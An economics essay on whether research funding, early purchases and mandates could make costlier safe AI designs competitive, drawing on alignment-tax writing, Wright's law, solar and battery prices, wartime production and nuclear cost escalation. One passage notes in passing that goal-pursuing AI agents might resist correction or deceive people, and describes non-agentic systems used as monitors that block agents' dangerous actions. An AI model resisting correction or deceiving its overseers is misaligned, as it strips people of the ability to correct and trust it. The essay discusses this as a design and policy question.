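# Whether investment and mandates can make costly safe AI designs cheap

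## What makes a safe AI design uncompetitive, and what could lower its cost

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, without serious harm to anyone else. This work usually makes a system more expensive, slower to develop or less capable than the best less safe alternative, and that disadvantage is called the alignment tax or, by some writers, the safety tax. According to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. The tax matters because AI companies compete, and a company with a high tax can lose customers to a rival with none.

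Solar panels, batteries and car-exhaust controls were also expensive at first, but they lost most of their cost disadvantage with help from research funding, early buyers and legal requirements. Nuclear power's costs did not fall in the same way. Which precedent fits safer AI depends partly on what the alignment tax consists of, because funding and legal requirements can reduce some parts of it much more easily than others.

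### The parts of the alignment tax

The "tax" includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on the term by the pseudonymous writers markovial and Dakara. In their account, it ranges from zero, where a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and has no reason to release an unaligned one, to a maximum, where alignment removes all of the system's usefulness. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between.

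Five things can make a safe AI design uncompetitive. Someone has to discover a method that works, though this research only needs to be done once. Each new model then needs extra training, which takes computing power and human labour. The finished system may need more computation for every answer, may reach customers months late, and may be unable to do some tasks at all.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, roughly estimated several of these in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written in the winter of 2022–23. He guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions, added 5–20% to GPT-3's development cost. Most of that expense did not depend on model size, so it would be a smaller share of a larger model's cost. The first round of alignment training took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a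 fairly good model in three because it could reuse much of its data and code. He warned against extrapolating from this speedup, however, because more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and the old infrastructure will not shorten the wait for those.

The most useful part of Leike's scheme converts lost performance into running cost. Suppose a safer model scores lower on some task but makes up the difference if it produces two answers and keeps the better one. Its running cost doubles, so the tax on that task is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the three extra answers raise the average cost by 30% (Leike counts all four as extra and gets 40%). Leike thinks even a 10% tax of this kind might be prohibitive where customers can switch suppliers easily. The conversion fails for tasks that the safer system cannot do with any number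 of attempts, and cheaper computing does not reduce that part of the tax.

The tax can also be negative. Leike noted that alignment training sometimes raised a model's scores on standard tests. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on building AI systems that follow the law, calls such a gain an "alignment subsidy".

### Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness

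A safer AI design can lose to its rivals during development or after release. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore separates training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. The resulting product is performance competitive if it would fill the economic roles that people want advanced AI to fill.

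One of Hubinger's examples is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Running it in a rich environment that is hard to simulate could cost far more than training a model to predict text, which would make it less competitive on training. But Hubinger points out that the lower cost of text prediction wouldn't matter if text prediction turned out to be insufficient for anything powerful. Another proposal, imitative amplification, repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. Hubinger expected it to be competitive for general decision-making but not for fine motor control. Its performance would also fall short if the hardest problems require flashes of insight that people cannot break down into smaller questions.

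Delay doesn't fit neatly under either performance or cost. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, treats it separately and argues that its importance depends on the kind of race. If the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, a project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI spreads through the economy over several decades, 100 days hardly matter, and cost and performance decide which designs prevail. A subsidy that makes a safer design cheaper would therefore help a good deal in the slow case but perhaps not at all in the fast one.

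All of Kokotajlo's definitions are relative to competing systems, and so is the alignment tax. A safer system can therefore get cheaper and still become less cost-competitive. If its cost per task drops from $10 to $5 while its rival's drops from $5 to $1, it goes from costing twice as much as the rival to costing five times as much.

### Agents, non-agents and safeguards

Much of the debate about safer designs concerns agents, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. In the paper's account, agency comes in degrees and grows with a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and the range of actions open to it (its affordances). (The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents, but safety researchers commonly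 use the phrase for single ones too.) A non-agentic AI system is built to predict, explain or answer, not to pursue goals by acting in the world. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero is developing. The attraction is that a system without goals of its own has no reason to resist correction or deceive people. The commercial drawback is that customers who want a job done must act themselves or find another system to do it. A non-agentic system can also be misused to build an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, if someone repeatedly asks it which step would best serve a goal, takes that step and reports the result.

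A developer can use a non-agentic system in two ways, with very different costs. The system can be an add-on safeguard that checks the actions an ordinary agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer then keeps the agent and every improvement that rivals' research brings to agents in general, and the tax is the cost of checking plus the loss of any useful actions wrongly blocked. Alternatively, the safer system can replace the agent, but it must then match, from its own training, abilities on which others have already spent heavily. Christiano's advice on the tax, as markovial and Dakara report it, is that developers and governments can become willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it. The two ways to reduce it follow the same division, since researchers can either make existing algorithms easier to align or advance different algorithms that are already alignable.

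Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests using expensive, specialised systems only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If all tasks are the same size, using a safe system that costs twenty times as much as an ordinary one for 1% of them raises the average cost by 19%. This approach depends on sorting tasks correctly, because a dangerous task mistaken for a routine one gets no protection.

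### Safety tax functions

So far we have treated the tax as a single number. In *Safety tax functions*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats it as varying with the power of the technology, so we can ask when it is highest and whether it ever goes away.

He starts with a potentially dangerous technology at capability level C and writes S for the level of safety needed to avert the danger at that level. S is then a function of C. To compare them he measures both by what went into them, in dollars or researcher-months, counting all the investment to date. The safety tax is the ratio

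t(C) = S(C) / C.

A tax of 10% means that developers who have put $100 million into capability need to have put $10 million into safety.

How S grows depends on the problem. Some problems only need to be solved once, after which applying the solution costs almost nothing and S levels off. Error-correcting codes dealt with noisy signals this way, and fire-resistant materials did much the same for building fires. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack, so S keeps rising. Even then, the tax stays constant if S grows in proportion to C, and falls if S grows more slowly. Many problems are mixed, with a large solution followed by modest upkeep, and even error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency a little.

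The table shows an invented example of each, with cumulative investment in millions of dollars and the tax in brackets. The mixed problem has the same costs as the once-and-done problem, plus upkeep of 2% of C.

| Capability investment C | S if once-and-done | S if mixed | S if ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 (1%) | 0.3 (3%) | 1 (10%) |
| 100 | 40 (40%) | 42 (42%) | 10 (10%) |
| 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 60 (6%) | 100 (10%) |
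| 10,000 | 40 (0.4%) | 240 (2.4%) | 1,000 (10%) |

The mixed column has the shape that Cotton-Barratt thinks is typical. The tax starts low, because a weak technology can do little damage, and climbs to a peak while researchers are still working out how to make the technology safe. It then settles towards an asymptote, the level that remains once nothing important is left to discover, which here is 2%. He thinks the height of the peak probably matters most to whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax, more than how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts or where the asymptote lies. A peak of 0.1% of capability investment would be fairly easy to manage, but a peak of 1,000 times capability investment would require very serious coordination.

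Suppose companies will pay at most 20% of C for safety. They can afford the ongoing problem at every stage. The mixed problem is far cheaper in the long run, but they cannot afford it when C reaches $100 million, because they have $20 million for safety and need $42 million. If a government or foundation supplied the missing $22 million, companies could get past the peak in cost and pay for safety themselves afterwards, so temporary support would have a lasting benefit. If companies would pay only 5%, the ongoing problem would need a subsidy that grew for as long as the technology did.

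Applying the model to AI takes more guesswork. In a sequel, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak while AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent and to be fairly low at technological maturity, though he is not very confident of either. Unlike solar power, AI can also be used to do research on itself. The necessary tax rises if AI systems automate work on capabilities before work on safety, and falls if they automate safety work first. He thinks capabilities are more likely to come first because progress in them is easier to score.

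The model also simplifies what money can do. Safety is a matter of degree, and for a poorly understood problem, achieving a small risk may take many times the investment needed for a moderate one, so nobody can know the right value of S in advance. A change in how developers build AI could make earlier safety work less relevant. Some safety work may be impossible to start until systems reach a certain level, and some takes time however large the budget.

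### The clean-energy analogy

The optimistic view is that the alignment tax will fall because people invest in lowering it. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), a post from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, compares aligned AI to renewable power. It argues that people dismissed clean energy as an expensive luxury for decades, until deliberate research, policy support and growing scale brought prices down. A watt of solar capacity cost $100 in the 1970s and now costs under 30 cents. In many regions solar and wind are cheaper than fossil fuels, so even buyers who don't care about the climate choose them. The post predicts that aligned AI will likewise become the competitive choice once reliability has commercial value.

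The post argues that some alignment techniques are already worth their cost, and that early investment will lower the cost of those that aren't. Its main example of the first claim is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train the model. The post says the leading companies use this technique because they could not compete without it, and it lists ten more that all reportedly improve performance. The only support for the second claim is a comparison with solar power; the post gives no record of falling costs for any safety technique. Techniques that help today's products are also weak evidence about later ones, and the post concedes that such methods are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems.

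The proposed policies follow the example of energy policy. Governments would offer computing credits, grants or preferential contracts to companies that adopt the best alignment methods, much as feed-in tariffs guaranteed a price for solar electricity. Data centres on federal land would set aside part of their computing power for alignment research that does not hold back capabilities.

One of the readers who objected in the comments said the whole case rests on the false assumption that unaligned superintelligence will not arrive soon enough to matter. The person who replied hoped there was enough time but gave no estimate. Solar power took roughly half a century to make the transition the post describes. The person who replied also argued that, since nobody knows how much time remains, advancing alignment is better than not doing so. The objector said this would be true if timelines were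 exogenous (fixed by forces outside the policy), but denied that they are. Presumably the worry is that alignment work that also makes AI more capable and profitable brings dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time for alignment.

Another reader asked whether officials could tell safety work from capabilities work that a company had relabelled to collect the subsidy. Any subsidy scheme invites some relabelling, but the problem is more serious here than it was for solar, because a meter measures how much electricity a panel delivers and no comparable instrument exists for alignment.

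Whether the analogy holds depends on several mechanisms from the economics of technology. An experience curve is the observed pattern that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, so early buyers make a product cheaper for later ones. Induced innovation is research redirected by a change in prices, subsidies or rules. A technology-forcing mandate sets a legal standard that existing technology cannot meet, or cannot meet affordably, and leaves industry to work out how to meet it. The Porter hypothesis is that well-designed regulation triggers innovation that offsets part or all of the cost of complying. Lock-in puts newer technologies at a disadvantage because an established one stays dominant when its early lead has made it cheaper, whether or not it was the best option. Neglect may explain part of the gap for non-agentic AI, which could be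 uncompetitive mainly because so few people have worked on it.

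## Experience curves and how costs fall with cumulative production

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Paul Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number a factory had built doubled. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found the same rate for American ships, aircraft and vehicles of the Second World War, but the rate was lower once they allowed for other causes of falling costs.

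Wright attributed falling costs to factory staff becoming practised, using materials better and getting better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, he also took care not to call his result a learning curve. Later researchers were less cautious and applied the pattern to whole industries and to products whose designs kept changing. Many governments now cite it when they subsidise a young technology.

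### A design that costs four times as much

The usual formula, known as Wright's law, is

c(x) = c₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output, which counts every unit made so far, and c(x) is the cost of unit number x. The first unit costs c₁, and the exponent b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x always multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). An exponent of 0.322 gives a learning rate of 20%, and 0.152 gives 10%. On a chart with logarithmic scales the curve is a straight line with slope −b, and analysts usually estimate b by fitting that line.

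Wright's own hypothesis concerned the average cost of all the aircraft built so far, rather than the cost of the newest one, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. If that average is proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −b, the newest unit costs about (1 − b) times the average once output is large, so both fall by the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles.

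Suppose a safer AI design costs four times as much as its rival, and the rival's cost stays fixed (a generous assumption, since rivals usually improve too). Let n be cumulative output as a multiple of today's. The two designs cost the same when 4 · n^(−b) = 1, which means n = 4^(1/b). At a 20% learning rate, this takes about 6.2 doublings, or a 74-fold rise in cumulative output. At 10%, it takes about 13.2 doublings, or a 9,100-fold rise, which is more than 120 times the output required at 20%.

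The extra money that someone must spend along the way is the learning investment. It is the gap between the two unit costs, added up over every unit made before parity:

L = ∫ (4 · n^(−b) − 1) dn, from n = 1 to n = 4^(1/b)

At 20%, this comes to about 30 times the rival's unit cost for each unit developers had already made at the start. If they had made 100 units and the rival cost $1 million per unit, buyers would pay about $3 billion more than if they had bought the rival. The table shows the example at each doubling of cumulative output, with the rival's unit cost set at 1.

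| Doublings | Cumulative output | Unit cost at 10% | Unit cost at 20% | Extra spending so far at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.20 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.24 | 2.56 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.92 | 2.05 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.62 | 1.64 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.36 | 1.31 | 24.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 2.13 | 1.05 | 30.1 |
| 6.2 | 74 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 30.3 |

Whether a subsidy is worthwhile can depend heavily on the learning rate. At a 10% learning rate, the learning investment is about 1,630 instead of 30, so the same 100 units would commit buyers to roughly $163 billion.

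The bill also grows in proportion to the output that already exists, because each doubling then requires more units. If 10 units had been produced so far instead of 100, the same design would need only $300 million at a 20% learning rate.

After parity, each unit costs less than the rival, so the savings can eventually repay the investment. In the example, ignoring interest, this happens once cumulative output has grown about 230-fold. But the savings may not go to those who made the investment. If competitors can copy what the first producer learned, they get the lower cost without paying for it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the early units. This is the main economic argument for public support.

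### Solar modules and lithium-ion batteries

Solar panels are the most famous example. ITRPV (2026), the German engineering association VDMA's annual International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics, reports a learning rate of 26% for solar modules from 1976 to 2025. Cumulative shipments doubled ten times between the end of 2003 and the end of 2025, from 3.1 to 3,178 gigawatts. At a 26% learning rate, ten doublings would cut the price by 95%, and the design in our example would need only a 24-fold rise in cumulative output to match its rival's cost.

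Solar modules sold for an average of $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, about a cent more than a year earlier. Prices had fallen steeply in 2023 and 2024, which ITRPV attributes partly to overcapacity. Factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year but shipped 706.

These figures are prices, whereas Wright's law describes costs. pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) reported that the benchmark price of Chinese modules reached $0.115 per watt in January 2026. Traders were reacting to the removal of export rebates and to higher cell prices, and manufacturers presumably had not become less efficient. By mid-November the benchmark had fallen to $0.106, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). Swings of this size could easily distort a learning rate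 measured over five years, though they barely affect one measured over fifty.

The price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen at a similar pace. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2021) estimates that the price per unit of energy capacity fell by 20% with each doubling of the cumulative market between 1992 and 2016, and by 24% for cylindrical cells alone. Colin McKerracher of the research firm BloombergNEF reports that battery packs fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. Pack prices fell in 2025 even though metals had become more expensive, because of overcapacity, fierce competition and a shift to cheaper lithium iron phosphate cells, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025).

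The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose by 5% in 2026 to $117 per kilowatt-hour, only the second annual increase since 2010 (Kothari 2026, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). (A rise from $108 would be 8%, but EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111, presumably after an adjustment for inflation.) Tariffs and more local production pushed the North American average up by 16% to $145, while packs in China averaged $88. Demand for grid storage also raised prices. Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply chains, told Kothari that she still expects prices to fall in the coming years. She thinks trade policy and shortages can disrupt prices in the near term but rarely change their direction over five or ten years.

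### What made solar modules cheaper

An experience curve shows how much costs fell, but not why. In *Beyond the learning curve*, Nemet (2006) used an engineering model of manufacturing costs to break down the fall in the cost of solar modules by cause. Between 1980 and 2001, larger factories accounted for 43% of the fall, more efficient modules for 30% and cheaper silicon for 12%. He concluded that learning from experience only weakly explained these changes. Much of the fall in the cost of silicon, for example, was due to the computer chip industry, which used the same material.

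*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) extended this kind of analysis to 2012. Higher module efficiency was again important, accounting for almost a quarter of the decline in cost. Among the activities that produced the technical changes, public and private research contributed most over the whole period, and economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001. Learning by doing, the practice effect that Wright described, contributed less than either.

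Early buyers still helped lower solar costs, though mainly indirectly. Kavlak and colleagues think that policies to expand the market played a key part, because a growing market gave companies a reason to build larger factories and pay for their own research. Both effects need checking before anyone applies the solar precedent to AI. Economies of scale may not give a safer design an advantage, because any savings on computation from a larger data centre would also benefit the rival design. Research is more promising, if sales of a safer design persuade companies to study that design rather than AI in general.

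### Whether production causes the fall in cost

The causation might also run the other way. People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so a falling price raises cumulative output and produces the same chart as if output had lowered the price. Costs can also fall because of progress elsewhere, such as better machine tools or a discovery in another industry. A subsidy for early buyers works only to the extent that production itself lowers cost.

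Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, put these possibilities into one model, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer set out in a simplified form. Cost depends on both experience and time:

c = c₀ · x^(−b) · e^(−at)

The new symbol a is the annual rate at which outside progress lowers cost, t is time in years, and c₀ is a constant. Demand grows at rate d for reasons of its own, and also rises by ε per cent for every 1% fall in price. Now suppose that an analyst ignores the outside progress and fits an ordinary experience curve. When output grows steadily, the exponent that the analyst measures is

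measured b = (a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

The measured exponent equals the true b if a is zero, but otherwise it can be badly wrong. Suppose experience has no effect, so b = 0, while outside progress lowers cost by 5% a year, demand grows by 10% a year on its own and ε is 1. The measured exponent is then 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, and the analyst reports a learning rate of 21%. A government that believed this figure might spend billions on early units without closing the fourfold cost gap any sooner, because the gap would close in about 28 years either way.

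Including time in the statistical analysis usually doesn't show how much of the fall in costs comes from cumulative output and how much from the passage of time. Output of a successful product tends to grow by a fairly steady percentage each year, so cumulative output rises almost in step with time, which makes it hard to separate their effects reliably.

The same problem explains why forecasts based on time alone do almost as well as those based on cumulative production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared several formulas on data from 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, but a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, came close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows why. If cumulative output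 grows by a steady 25% a year, a 20% learning rate implies that cost falls by about 7% a year, so the two laws give the same forecast.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts only when production leaves its usual path, for example because a government has ordered much more of a product. This is the case that matters for subsidies and mandates. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues say that Moore's law is just as good for forecasting business as usual, but that Wright's law can predict the effect of a policy if experience causes costs to fall. They also cite evidence against that causal claim from Funk and Magee (2015), who found large technical improvements in products that companies had hardly begun to make.

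### Military production in the Second World War

The Second World War provides a rough natural experiment on whether experience causes costs to fall. The American government ordered huge quantities of many products based on battlefield needs rather than price, and the United States made about two thirds of all the military equipment produced by both sides. Output rose very quickly, levelled off and then dropped, so cumulative output was less closely correlated with time than usual.

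Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The most detailed had monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles, some from Ford's archives. The second, built partly from a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives, had an early and a late unit cost for 523 products. The third had contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with a time trend representing outside progress. For the unit costs and contract prices, but not the labour hours, they also added an estimate of the experience producers had before the war.

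The learning rates in the table are conversions of their exponents, after allowing for the time trend.

| Records | Series or products | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 7% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and outside progress had contributed about equally. Ford's M-20 armoured car shows the effect of experience most clearly. Monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept falling. If high monthly output alone had kept costs down, costs should have risen again when output dropped.

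Other evidence from the war is less favourable. Mishina (1999) found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped growing when production slowed. Economists long treated the Liberty cargo ships as a textbook case of learning by doing, until Thompson (2001) found better data on shipyard equipment and attributed most of the gain to investment in that equipment. The three datasets don't settle this dispute, because without product-level figures for research, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could not separate the effect of practice on the factory floor from that of research that grew along with production.

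The contract prices are the weakest of the three. They cover few series, and the effect of experience disappears when each branch gets its own time trend. Results also varied widely between products. The paper suggests that a demand subsidy is likely to work only where a product's history already shows a favourable relationship, and a new AI design has no such history.

Still, the study is good evidence that large orders can lower costs, and it roughly indicates how much to discount an ordinary experience curve. If we measure a 20% learning rate but only half of the exponent reflects experience, the true learning rate is about 11%. Closing a fourfold cost gap through production alone would then require cumulative output to rise about 5,500-fold, rather than 74-fold at the full 20% rate. Outside progress would shorten the wait, but it would probably help the rival design too.

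Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Boeing settled the design of the B-17 after building 134 of an eventual 6,981. Long runs of a fixed design suit Wright's law, so the results are harder to apply to technologies that producers redesign every year or two.

### How well experience curves forecast

A curve might predict the future well enough to be useful even if the explanation for it is wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. They applied the generalised Moore's law to 53 technologies and found that the forecast errors of very different technologies followed a common pattern after adjusting for how erratic each had been. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues did the same with Wright's law for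 51 products and technologies, and their method also worked reasonably well.

Their estimates of uncertainty are at least as useful as the forecasts. In the simplest version, with output growing steadily, the variance of the forecast error (measured on the logarithm of cost) is

σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

Here σ is the typical size of a year's random change in cost, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has seen. The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second grows faster because the effect of a small mistake about the trend increases every year.

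Suppose a technology's cost typically fluctuates around its trend by 10% a year. A ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes then has a standard error of about 0.55 in the natural log of cost, so a miss of one standard error would leave the true cost 73% above the forecast or 42% below it. With thirty yearly changes, those figures fall to 44% and 31%. No AI safety technique has thirty years of cost data, and few have five.

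Errors in the learning rate also affect a forecast of parity more than a forecast of cost. In our fourfold example, cumulative output has to rise 28-fold if the true rate is 25%, and about 370-fold if it is 15%. Even if we knew that the rate lay between these two figures, the output required would still be uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

Forecasters have nevertheless been too pessimistic about clean energy when they ignored experience curves. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

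Not every expensive technology deserves the same optimism. In their test, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues assumed that forecasters knew future production, whereas a government must guess whether anyone will buy a new design. Technologies that never sold in quantity leave little data, so they are probably scarce in these collections. Some widely used technologies, such as nuclear power, have not become steadily cheaper with experience.

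### What could count as experience for an AI design

Wright could measure cumulative production by counting aircraft. It isn't clear what the equivalent unit is for AI, because a developer trains a model once and can then copy it almost for free. The unit could be a training run, a query to a deployed model or an hour of research, and these choices lead to quite different policies.

Training runs are the closest to what Wright counted, since the same staff repeat a task with tools and data they have used before. The speedup Leike reported in OpenAI's alignment training fits this, but nobody can calculate a learning rate from it without knowing how many runs came in between. Each run also tends to produce a different model, so the work resembles building a series of new aircraft designs more than a long production run of one design. Large runs are also expensive, and a developer that had trained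 ten models of a safer design would need to bring the total to about 740 to achieve a 74-fold rise in cumulative runs.

Queries are much easier to accumulate. A popular product could multiply its total 74-fold fairly quickly, and its users would expose many ordinary mistakes. But answering queries improves a system only if the developer records what went wrong and changes something. Queries also provide little experience with rare, catastrophic failures, because almost none of them come close to causing one. A company could serve billions of customers and learn a lot about making a safer system fast and pleasant to use, but very little about making it safe.

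Research hours are probably the best candidate for what lowers the cost of a new AI design, because so much of the fall in solar costs came from research. However, research hours are an input, and Wright's law is based on cumulative output. If research hours drive the cost down, governments should fund research directly, and early purchases would help only by giving companies a reason to do more of it. Research hours also vary in value far more than aircraft do, and they become harder to count when AI systems do some of the research.

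An experience curve for safe AI has to track the cost of doing the same task at the same level of risk, because cutting costs by dropping a safety check is not progress. Developers can measure computing costs easily, but they have no agreed way to measure the risk.

The unit used to measure production can change a forecast even when everyone agrees on the past data. Suppose the cost of a safer design halves while training runs increase fourfold and queries a thousandfold. The learning rate is then 29% per doubling of training runs, or 7% per doubling of queries, and both curves fit the data perfectly. If a mandate then multiplied queries by another thousand while developers only doubled their training runs, the curve based on queries would predict a further 50% fall in cost, and the one based on training runs a 29% fall.

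## Why some technologies do not get cheaper

The exponent in an experience curve can also be negative, so that each doubling of cumulative output raises the cost of the next unit. Nuclear power is the best-documented example. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) studied 107 American nuclear plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%, which means the cost per watt more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled.

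We can learn little about AI from this history if the causes were specific to nuclear power, such as public fear of radiation. But if they come from features that other technologies share, a safer AI design with those features might stay expensive too.

### Rising costs in France

France offers a fairer test than the United States, where many companies built reactors to different plans while safety rules kept changing. One nationalised utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered French reactors in large batches under stable regulation, and it had 58 by 2000. Construction costs rose anyway, which Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, called "negative learning". An earlier version of his study, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), estimates that a kilowatt of capacity rose from about 4,200 francs in 1974 to 14,500 francs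 for the last four reactors, both in 1998 prices. Average construction time doubled from 63 to 126 months, while the cost of running the finished reactors stayed flat.

Grubler mainly blames design changes. The first 34 reactors used a 900-megawatt design licensed from the American company Westinghouse. EDF then moved to 1,300 megawatts, hoping for economies of scale, while manufacturers pressed for more French components. The French atomic energy commission wanted an entirely French design, and got one in the last four reactors. The new designs were safer, but safety was never the main motive, so he thinks its influence on cost is "likely to be small", though he did not calculate a percentage.

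He also had to infer the cost of each reactor from annual spending on the whole programme. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used figures that France's national audit office released in 2012. They found a smaller rise, and found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. However, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, say the audit figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. The size of the French increase is therefore still disputed, but both sides agree that the later, larger reactors cost more. EDF may have saved money by repeating a design, then lost those savings when it switched to a new one.

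### Whether rising costs are inevitable

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that researchers had relied too heavily on evidence from France and the United States. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of the world total. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods, so they concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Their best example is South Korea, where costs fell continuously. According to a summary of the same title from the Breakthrough Institute, the research centre where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, South Korea began with large imported reactors, and a single utility designs, builds, owns and operates them all.

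Koomey and colleagues replied that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility without an independent audit. They also objected to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction and therefore much of the added cost of delays. They had a stake in this, since Lovering and colleagues had criticised their earlier work. They make a good case that rising costs have been normal, but not that they are inevitable.

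China is now a stronger counterexample than South Korea. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. The paper mainly credits China's switch from imported to domestic equipment, some of which cost half as much. It also credits stable regulation and cheap loans to state-owned companies. The figures come from news reports, yearbooks and planning documents, because audited accounts are not available.

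Liu attributes little of the saving to experience in *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a talk on the same data. Chinese construction companies got faster at structural work, which is much the same at every plant, but installation companies got slower because equipment differs between models and has become more complicated. A country can also save only once by replacing expensive suppliers with cheap ones, and this may not work elsewhere. A Chinese reactor that costs about $2 per watt in China costs twice that in Pakistan.

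### Safety rules, changing designs and lost productivity

In the United States, costs rose even when the reactor design stayed the same. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied four standard designs separately and found that costs rose for all of them. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. For one Westinghouse design, indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987.

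To see what caused the increases, they modelled in detail the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety inspections and procedures that interfered with work on site, another 30% or so to research and development, which here mostly means design changes, and the remaining 40% or so to other declines in workers' performance. According to interviews about plants of the period, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews.

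The 30% share for safety is probably too low, because some of the design changes and new quality controls that the study counts as research also served safety. The building accounted for only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the shares could be different for a whole plant. Still, no other study here gives percentages.

| Study | Change in cost | Safety rules | Changing designs | Lost productivity |
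|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grubler, France | Up about 3.5 times | Small effect, no percentage | Main cause, no percentage | No estimate |
| Lovering and colleagues, seven countries | Varied, with the steepest rise in the US | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues, US containment building | More than doubled | About 30% | About 30% | About 40% |
| Liu and colleagues, China | Halved, then stable | Stable rules helped, no percentage | Standard designs helped, no percentage | High productivity helped, no percentage |

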